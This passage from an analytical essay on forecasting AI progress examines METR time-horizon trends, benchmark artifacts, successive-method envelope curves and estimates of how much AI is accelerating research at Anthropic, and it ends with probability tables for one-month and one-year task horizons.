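Lewis thinks the acceleration may come from the tests. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models. Tests released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do, so the same gain in ability raises scores by more. The index is meant to correct for this, but it can only do so by assuming that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve.

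METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter consists mostly of single steps, such as picking out the right file, while most of the rest are tasks with many steps. A small gain in accuracy per step raises the success rate more on a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 97% per step, it will complete the task 54% of the time. Scores should therefore climb faster once a model has mastered the single steps, and METR's trend does steepen at a score of about 25%. If Lewis is right, the index and the horizon agree about 2024 because both have this flaw.

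Kwa and colleagues removed the short tasks, refitted the trend for 2023–25 and extended it backwards. They judged that it agreed with the trend since 2019, but Lewis points out that the trend fitted to the longer tasks was still steeper. Because reasoning models and reasoning tests arrived together, the data so far can't really separate the two explanations.

Someone forecasting the horizon may not need to know whether the kink came from the tests or from a real acceleration. If the tests caused it, the faster pace is what steady progress looks like on long tasks, and it should continue for as long as the tasks stay similar. There would then have been no temporary boost from reinforcement learning to wear off, so Kokotajlo's reason for expecting the old pace to return would no longer apply. Forecasters who doubt that progress really accelerated would have more reason to extend the recent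 trend.

The units matter more for claims about the speed of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic refers to progress on the ECI. The estimate compares two slopes, so it depends on a point representing the same amount of progress at the top of the index as lower down. If it doesn't, Anthropic's models are still climbing the index faster, but their progress may not be twice as fast.

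### Equal multiples and unequal steps

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined a narrower question, whether a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same thing everywhere on METR's scale. They reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape instead:

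log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of human time)

The fitted curve, f, is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

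To test this, they divided the tasks into five groups by family and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their flexible model beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this criticism affects horizons from the GPT-4 era much more than the recent ones from which forecasts start.

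Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability in log-odds, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures time. Each extra unit of this ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, so the scale is an interval scale of sorts, and METR's exponential is a straight line on it. But the scale covers only the ability to solve tasks like METR's, and it assumes that every task separates weak AIs from strong ones equally sharply, which Lewis disputes.

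The longest task in this data takes a person about 30 hours, and the curve may not stay straight beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a modest improvement in AI could raise the horizon from one week to one month. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even while AI improves as steadily as before. A forecast of a one-month horizon assumes that neither happens.

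Errors in the human times matter less for the trend, because they change the horizons far more than the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check couldn't account for the possibility that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's.

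Changing the definition of a horizon makes a much bigger difference. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months over the same period.

Human success also falls as tasks get longer, and the new horizon is the task length at which humans and the AI succeed equally often. If the AI's log-odds of success fall with slope β and the humans' with slope β_H, a given gain in ability moves the logarithm of the new horizon β/(β − β_H) times as far as it moves the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The observed ratio of about 3.6 would follow if β_H were 72% of β. Because the two horizons have different doubling times, anyone who quotes a doubling time has to specify which horizon it describes.

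### How a test can create a plateau or hide one

Ho and colleagues point out that a test can compare models only while their scores are well above zero and well below 100%, and that models pass through that range quickly.

The Remote Labor Index is passing through it now. This test gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

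The odds of success rose 27-fold, from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. If they rise 27-fold again over the next 13 months, the score will reach 95%, and after another 13 months at that rate it will reach 99.8%. The successive gains would be 39, 54 and 5 points. The last gain would look like a plateau, even though the odds had improved at the same rate throughout.

Tests can also hide a plateau, especially near the top of their range, where METR's January 2026 suite became unreliable. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had become "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" there. If models had stopped improving at a 20-hour horizon, METR's estimates would have scattered widely around 20 hours, and the plateau might have gone unnoticed for many releases. In an informal poll about what the horizon would be at the end of 2026, METR's staff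 gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

Near the top of the suite, a better model can get a lower estimate. When Lewis changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its 50% horizon fell by about 25%. This happens because METR fits each model's results with an S-shaped curve that has only two adjustable numbers. Removing unexpected failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. METR (2026) describes a related problem, in which doing better on tasks that a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon.

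A steady supply of new tests could hide a plateau, because designers tend to aim at what current models can almost do. If AI progress were stalling while each new test separated models more finely than the last, scores could keep rising at the usual pace, and an index built from them might not show the stall. Lewis doesn't claim this has happened, and the same mechanism could equally hide an acceleration.

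### Work that a computer can't mark

Most of METR's original tasks have an automatic scorer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a quick and reliable signal of success. The tests therefore concentrate on the kinds of work where developers can most easily improve their models. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own result, since the three measures on which progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics.

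Similar trends on other tests are less reassuring than they seem. A critic replying to this defense at Transformer argues that many of those tests also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long humans would take, and that developers train aggressively for all of them. Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not be a useful guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that a later study of a wide range of paid work found the same.

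In its November 2026 update, METR tried to test models on more than such tasks. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at this work, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades only rank models, so they show progress but can't yield a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

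Company data suggest that AI agents can handle much longer tasks on tests than in real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This puts their 50% horizon for such work at about two and a half hours, compared with roughly 40 hours on METR's new suite.

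A gap of this size is about four doublings. If the horizon for real work doubles every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's tasks, real work is a little over a year behind. The success rate was 23% in March, so the odds nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds are again proportional to the horizon, the horizon for this work doubled about every four and a half months, only slightly slower than on METR's tasks. This calculation is rough, partly because staff may hand over different tasks as the models improve.

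Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that the gap is widening. At 80% success, Naam converts the best model's ECI score into a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

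Both readings could be right, because agents' ability to succeed some of the time may be improving faster than their reliability. Neither set of data shows a plateau. For someone who needs only one good result out of several attempts, forecasts from METR's trend may be about a year too early. For someone who needs reliable work without supervision, the error could be much larger and still growing.

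### Forecasting a named task

Suppose someone forecasts that by the end of 2028 an AI system will, without help, take over work on a specified piece of software and deliver a specified new version that passes the owner's tests. Whether the forecast comes true doesn't depend on which scale of capability is correct, or on whether a correct scale exists. Lewis similarly advises replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones, such as questions about security incidents, insurance premiums or jobs, and arguing about those in their own terms.

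The forecaster still has to choose an axis, because the predicted date depends on it. A straight line through the horizons in minutes put a one-month horizon almost 70 years away, while one through their logarithms put it a few years away. The forecaster can choose the axis on which extended trends have better predicted later models, which so far is clearly the logarithmic one, without believing that either axis shows true capability.

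However, a model's horizon is only a rough guide to whether it can complete a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, every run had the same outcome in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and a formula like METR's gave the right odds. A model with a one-month horizon would probably complete some month-long projects almost every time and others almost never. By March 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, but AI agents had already written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Both projects have unusually clear specifications. If a project is as hard for AI as a typical task ten times as long, a forecast based on the project's length will be about a year too early at the current pace of progress.

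## Whether new methods will replace exhausted ones

Whichever axis a forecaster chooses, a trend can outlast today's methods only if better ones replace them. Both sides can agree that the gains from any one method eventually level off, but they disagree about whether progress across successive methods will level off too.

### Envelope curves

By the 1960s, technological forecasters could chart such a sequence. As MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* explains, they plotted an S-curve for each generation of a technology, then drew one long curve, the envelope, that touched them all. They extended the envelope rather than the current generation's curve.

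The physicist Robert Ayres defended trend extrapolation. The reasoning is that large systems have inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than to break. In *Turning Point* (2006), a paper about why exponential growth might end, Ayres still called this the strongest argument for expecting economic growth to continue.

A small example shows what the envelope needs. Suppose three methods, A, B and C, have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each follows a logistic curve:

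performance = ceiling / (1 + 4^(m − year))

Here m is the year of the inflection point, which is 3 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. Developers always use whichever method is best at the time. In the last column, C is delayed by four years.

| Year | A | B | C | Best method | Best method if C is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
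| 5 | 9.4 | 20 | 3.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 10 | 80 | 59 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 10 | 94 | 200 | 200 | 94 |
| 9 | 10 | 98 | 500 | 500 | 98 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6 | 800 | 800 | 99.6 |
| 11 | 10 | 99.9 | 941 | 941 | 99.9 |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 985 | 985 | 200 |

If C is on time, the best performance grows tenfold every three years, and the yearly figures stay within 16% of an exact exponential up to year 10. If C is late, performance rises by only 6% between years 8 and 11, then doubles in a year. Someone who announced a plateau in year 9 would be right for two years and then badly wrong. But performance doesn't return to the old trend, because every later milestone that depends on C comes four years late.

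The envelope's growth rate depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how long the next method takes to arrive, not on how fast any one method improves. To predict when C will arrive, forecasters therefore need data on C, since even perfect data on B won't show it. In year 7, the best performance is 80 whether C is on time or late, but C itself has already reached 59 if it is on time and only 0.2 if it is late. This makes promising methods worth testing before they take the lead.

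Ge and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, while an envelope forecast assumes an unlimited supply of successors, and neither assumption comes from the curves.

### How regular is the succession in practice?

Real technologies improve much less smoothly than the ones in the table. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 technology-years of data, and found that Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies even within a single market. The paper's model, Step And Wait, treats progress as jumps of varying size separated by waits of varying length. It predicted performance better than traditional S-curve models.

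In lighting, for example, Sood and Tellis describe how gas discharge lamps stopped improving and lost their lead to arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge lamps improved substantially and retook the lead. Lighting as a whole could keep improving meanwhile because arc discharge lamps were available, as defenders of the envelope would expect. But the case also shows that a method can look exhausted for a long time and then improve again.

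Sood and colleagues found that technologies with long average waits between improvements still improved by large amounts when they did improve, so a period without progress is a poor reason to dismiss a method. They also found that technologies improved less often and by smaller amounts as the number of competing technologies grew. This counts against the argument that having many rival approaches makes progress reliable. But the finding concerns the pace of each technology, and the best performance across ten slow technologies may still rise quickly.

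Moore's law may have been unusually regular partly because people believed in it. Sood and colleagues cite Gordon Moore's view that chip companies invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors did. Published trends in AI could have a similar effect if companies plan around them and search for new methods to keep up, but the search may not succeed.

### From larger models to reasoning, and then?

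The shift from larger models to reasoning models is the clearest example so far of one AI method taking over from another. OpenAI released o1-preview two months before the reports of weaker returns from pretraining, so the new method arrived before the old one was exhausted. Reasoning models then improved faster than other models on most of the measures Epoch AI examined, and overall progress sped up.

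This is only one case of a new method replacing an old one, and the source of the gains in 2026 is harder to identify. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, weighs several explanations for the jump in performance that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model may simply be larger. It costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large, and developers can't keep making jumps like that at the same pace. Models may also have begun to learn general skills for working as agents, which would help with tasks of every length, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd considers size one of the two most plausible explanations and research productivity less plausible.

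If size was the main cause, the newest gains came partly from the method that people had declared exhausted in 2024, much as gas discharge lamps returned to the lead. Part of the recent speed-up would then be a one-time jump, and forecasters who treat it as a continuing trend would predict too much progress.

### Breakthroughs and small improvements

The main objection is that the run of breakthroughs may end, and this is hard to answer directly. Ge and colleagues write of the run so far that "there is no guarantee that it will continue to be the case". Even someone who is sure that another method will come can't say how long a plateau will last before it does.

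The usual reply is that progress may depend less on rare breakthroughs than on a steady supply of small improvements. If breakthroughs arrive at random, once every three years on average, there is a 37% chance of none in any given three years and a 14% chance of none in six. Twenty small improvements a year, each raising efficiency by 6.5%, would together multiply it by 3.5, the yearly rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate for algorithms. If these also arrive at random, and 20 is the average, the chance of a year with fewer than ten is about one in 200.

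Small improvements therefore make a trend much steadier, but only if they are independent. If all 20 refine the same method, they will run out together when that method reaches its limit.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports both sides to some extent. It reports that most so-called algorithmic progress may come from better training data, which sounds gradual. But much of the measured efficiency gain might also come from a few innovations that work better with more computing power. Those gains would shrink if computing power stopped growing, even if there were no shortage of ideas. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of this progress by nearly a factor of ten, so measurements can't yet settle the question.

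### Did the AI winters interrupt a trend?

The two AI winters look like the obvious historical test. If a lack of new methods had stopped progress, measured performance should have flattened during those periods.

Computer chess kept improving during the second AI winter. The program Belle had reached master strength in 1983. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

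Chess programs improved largely by examining more positions. Belle could search about 160,000 a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, so search speed doubled roughly every 16 months between the two. Much of this gain came from better chips, which the computer industry was developing for customers who had no interest in AI. The chess trend continued because its main driver didn't depend on enthusiasm for AI.

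Today's trend depends heavily on rising spending, which investors would cut if they lost faith in AI. A third AI winter could therefore break the trend directly, whereas the first two could not do that to the trend in chess.

Some methods did stall. Expert systems, which applied rules written by hand, lost much of their market in the late 1980s. Neural networks fell out of favor around 1970, revived in the 1980s, and came to dominate the field only after 2012. No one has a yearly measure of general AI ability from that time comparable to METR's, so we can't tell whether progress as a whole paused or just moved to problems that attracted less attention. The winters clearly interrupted funding and lowered expectations, but they are weak evidence about whether measured trends usually survive, because chess is the only measured trend here and its driver was unusually well protected.

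### AI as a source of new methods

AI systems could help researchers find the next method sooner. Evidence that they speed up parts of the work is now fairly strong. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code as before, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that measures time saved instead of counting lines of code. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two AI models, not work with and without AI, and it is a pilot on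 a single task with an easily measured result.

Faster work on individual tasks may not speed up overall progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most serious attempt to measure whether overall progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It then compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

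The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the change look bigger than it was.

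The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. On that reading, a larger model produced a one-time gain and progress also accelerated, and only the acceleration should be projected forward.

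### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR reached its estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration by judgment rather than measurement. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this conclusion.

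The interviews that Brinsa describes give mixed evidence on how much AI contributed to Anthropic's speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but staff had no consensus on how much of the company's speed-up came from AI.

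Cotra argues that 12 is less absurd than it sounds. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better software, so if training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts this at two to three times. Software progress in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, it grows with the square root of each:

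software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

Speeding up progress two to three times through labor alone then takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is that it takes ten times as much.

The calculation depends on the words "through labor alone". In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, not for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on research compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of their joint effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's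 share below half.

How long the acceleration can last depends partly on its source. The part from research compute will run into the same limits of money and chips as everything else developers buy. The part from AI labor could compound, since better models would help build better ones, but it could also fade. By Cotra's own account, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

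Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the most important part on trust. The assessment also mainly covers tasks with clear answers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of this. So far, then, AI has mostly helped people test ideas faster, and it is less clear that it can supply a successor to reasoning.

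A forecast that allows for a plateau should also allow for progress to speed up beyond the trend. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The time horizon's current doubling time of 3.6 months presumably already includes some of the acceleration, so halving it because of METR's report would partly count the same gain twice. But the pace could still change again in either direction.

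A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would have to double 5.6 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At the current pace, that would happen in August 2028. If progress became twice as fast from now on, it would happen in September 2027, and if progress became half as fast, in April 2030. A forecaster who allowed only for a slowdown would leave out the dates between September 2027 and August 2028.

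## What separates a justified projection from a naive one

Anyone can defend a trend line or a plateau indefinitely if they never say what would count against it. When a model falls below the line, defenders of the trend can call the result noise. When a model passes a predicted ceiling, critics can raise the ceiling. Evidence can settle the dispute only if both sides commit themselves beforehand. To justify a projection, a forecaster should:

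- name the quantity and the date
- widen the error with time
- give a probability that the trend changes before that date
- check that the drivers can last that long
- beat a damped trend on data that played no part in the fit
- say in advance which results would refute the projection.

It is hard to define precisely what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Even "month-long tasks" is ambiguous. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), counts every hour of a calendar month, about 730 (43,830 minutes), while METR counts only 167 working hours. The difference is 2.1 doublings, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. Doubling times also vary by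 type of task. The OECD paper lists times from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

The damped trend, in which each step is smaller than the last, is a useful comparison because it did so well in forecasting contests. The forecast that started from one hour in February 2025 and doubled every four months gave 37 hours for November 2026. If each four-month step is a tenth smaller than the one before, the forecast falls to 14 hours. METR found about 40 hours. The damped version was closer for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but further off for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. So the undamped trend has passed this test so far, though on only one series and during a period when progress sped up.

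Saying in advance what would refute a forecast narrows disputes, though it doesn't always end them. To meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, capabilities must advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's November 2026 report shows that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it, so the two still disagree, but by months rather than years.

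Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use something similar, which they call reassessment triggers. Their examples are AI systems independently completing software projects of several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both would bring forecasts forward, so a fair list also needs results that would push them back.

People who forecast a plateau should meet the same standard by naming a date or a ceiling and saying how flat a plateau is. One workable definition is that no model more than doubles today's horizon within two years. A slowdown to one doubling every seven months would not count, because it would multiply the horizon by about 11 in that time. The single logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted implied a ceiling of three to four hours. Later models passed that ceiling, but the curve was still more useful than the slogan about sigmoids,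 which no result could contradict.

### An illustration: tasks of one working month

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, the best model METR has measured will have a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours. Faisal relays a starting point of about 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, so reaching 167 hours would take about 2.1 more doublings. The weights below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

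The horizon reaches 167 hours in July 2027 if the trend persists, in February 2028 if the doubling time immediately returns to seven months, and never if progress stops now.

The persistence rule gives an 82% chance that the trend lasts the 7.4 months until July 2027 if it began in early 2024, and a 92% chance if it began in 2019. The trend's drivers look fairly secure over so short a period, since much of the computing capacity for 2027 is already under construction. But reinforcement learning's share of training can't keep rising, which is a reason to expect a slowdown.

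AI's contribution to research could also fade. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power. That rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but Davidson still thinks one could appear later. The illustration therefore gives persistence 70%, slowdown 25% and plateau 5%.

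The error has to grow with time. Measured in doublings, let it be:

standard error = √(0.5² + (0.25 × n)²)

Here n is the number of doublings expected by the forecast date. The 0.5 allows for the starting horizon possibly being off by a factor of two in either direction. The 0.25 allows for a standard error of 25% in the growth rate. This is more than twice the error implied by METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, because the estimated doubling time has also shifted when the tasks changed. If the trend persists, the forecast's standard error grows from half a doubling today to about one doubling at the end of 2027 and 1.8 at the end of 2028.

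| Scenario | Weight | Chance by end of June 2027 | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend persists, doubling every 3.6 months | 70% | 48% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Slowdown, doubling every 7 months | 25% | 4% | 41% | 93% |
| Plateau | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 34% | 76% | 93% |

A naive projection would give a single date, July 2027. But the chance of reaching the target by the end of June is only about a third, and it would be slightly below one half even if the trend were certain to continue. The table leaves out the possibility of further acceleration and assumes that any slowdown or plateau begins immediately, so its estimates are probably a little low.

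The important inputs change in a longer forecast. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings away, which would take 20 months at the current pace. Under the persistence rule, the trend has a 63% chance of lasting that long if it began in early 2024. With weights of 50% for persistence, 35% for slowdown and 15% for a plateau, the chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2028 is 40%.

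| Change to one input | One-month horizon by end of 2027 | One-year horizon by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 76% | 40% |
| Starting horizon 20 hours, not 40 | 52% | 29% |
| Starting horizon 80 hours, not 40 | 92% | 51% |
| Current doubling time 4.3 months, not 3.6 | 71% | 29% |
| Slowdown to 14 months, not 7 | 66% | 39% |
| 15 points moved from persistence to plateau | 62% | 28% |

For the one-month target, the starting horizon matters most, because an error of a factor of two is one doubling and only about two remain. The usual advice that the growth rate matters more applies to targets many doublings away. For the one-year target, a modest error in the doubling time or a higher chance of a plateau matters as much as halving the starting horizon.

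Errors in the measured times humans take to complete tasks affect the starting horizon far more than they affect the doubling time. Better human timings for long tasks would therefore improve a forecast of month-long tasks more than another year of debate about the curve.

An earlier forecast provides a small test of this method. In May 2026, METR considered measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, or 14.5 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months and 24 months at a doubling time of seven. Under the persistence rule, a seven-year-old trend had an 85% chance of lasting another 14.5 months, and a 28-month-old trend had a 66% chance. By November, the horizon should have reached 45 hours at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one. The reported figure of about 40 hours is too rough to show which pace was closer.

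### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

Six months is often too short to notice a change of pace. If the doubling time changes from T₁ to T₂, then after t months the horizon is below the old trend by a factor of:

shortfall = 2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes on the January 2026 tasks, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was proportionally about as wide. Measurement error alone could therefore explain a single model falling below the trend by up to a factor of about two.

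| Doubling time changes from 4 months to | Shortfall after 6 months | Shortfall after 12 months | Months until the shortfall is a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Never doubles again | 2.8 | 8.0 | 4 |

A plateau would show within a few months, but a mild slowdown could go unnoticed for more than a year and a half. During that time, defenders of the trend could keep saying in good faith that it was holding, and critics could in equally good faith point to every model below the trend line. Some models would fall below the line even if progress had not slowed.

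Measuring more models is only a limited help in detecting a slowdown. Suppose the doubling time goes from four months to eight, and METR measures four models at equal intervals after the change, with independent errors. The average of the four measurements is twice as precise as a single one, but the early models would be only slightly below the old trend, so the slowdown would still take about six and a half months to show.

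The acceleration of 2024 took about two years to become obvious, which shows how slowly a change of pace becomes clear. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. By METR's January 2026 update, the estimate for all models since 2024 was 89 days on the new tasks and 109 days on the old ones. The estimate was well below 210 days even on the old tasks, so much of the change came from newer models rather than new tasks.

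Limits on the tests can delay detection further. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't put an upper bound on its abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, partly because of information from Anthropic. The result is good evidence against a plateau but poor evidence against an acceleration, because a model well above the trend might have done just as well.

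The illustration can now include a result that would refute part of it. By 20 July 2027, the horizon should be about 187 hours if the trend persists, 88 if it slows as described, and 40 if it has stopped. An estimate of 60 hours would be a factor of three below the persisting trend, too large a gap to attribute to ordinary error. But it would be within a factor of 1.5 of both other scenarios, so it would not show whether progress had slowed or stopped. It would therefore not justify announcing a plateau or continuing to quote a doubling time of 3.6 months.

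### Observations that would change the forecast

People in all three camps can agree in advance on what they would conclude from particular observations.

| Observation | For those who expect the trend to continue | For those who expect it to bend | For those who forecast causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times lengthen on several independent test suites | Adopt the slower pace and restart the trend's age | Right about a slowdown, and about a plateau only if doubling times keep lengthening | Identify the driver that weakened, or admit that the model lacks one |
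| Computing power and research keep growing, but abilities don't | The default has failed | The strongest evidence for exhausted methods | The assumed link between inputs and abilities is wrong |
| Investment stalls | No change yet, since capacity already under construction can sustain progress for a while | Right only if progress then slows | Predict a slowdown with a date, and abandon the model if it doesn't come |
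| Test scores rise, but results on real work stay flat | The trend holds only for test tasks | Right about usefulness, wrong about test performance | Add reliability and judgment as separate limits |
| Doubling times shorten while other inputs grow as before | The old trend has broken upward | Evidence against a nearby ceiling | Consider AI's help with research as a driver |

The suites in the first row have to be independent because a change in tasks can look like a change in the pace of progress. For the same reason, a longer doubling time on METR's suite alone would be weak evidence of a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method uses models' release dates only to plot horizons, not to estimate them. METR therefore found the exponential trend in its data rather than building it into the estimates, and a real slowdown could also show up in them.

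The second row describes what would most damage the case for persistence. If investment stalled and progress slowed, people could still argue that more money would restart it. They couldn't argue that if progress slowed while computing power, staff and experiments all kept growing at their old rates. Confirming such a plateau would take time, though, because a new method might be only a year away.

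As of November 2026, nobody has observed the first three. Spending is still growing fast, and the horizon is growing at least as fast as it was in 2025. The last row fits Anthropic's recent progress fairly well, though after a year of that progress METR is still very unsure how large the speed-up is.

Results on real work are improving, at least at OpenAI, but they look much weaker when judged by reliable success. Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on such company data instead of tests that a computer can grade. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's view that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Even if the horizon trend holds, a forecaster making claims about jobs has to answer that question separately.

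### Published scenarios that include a plateau

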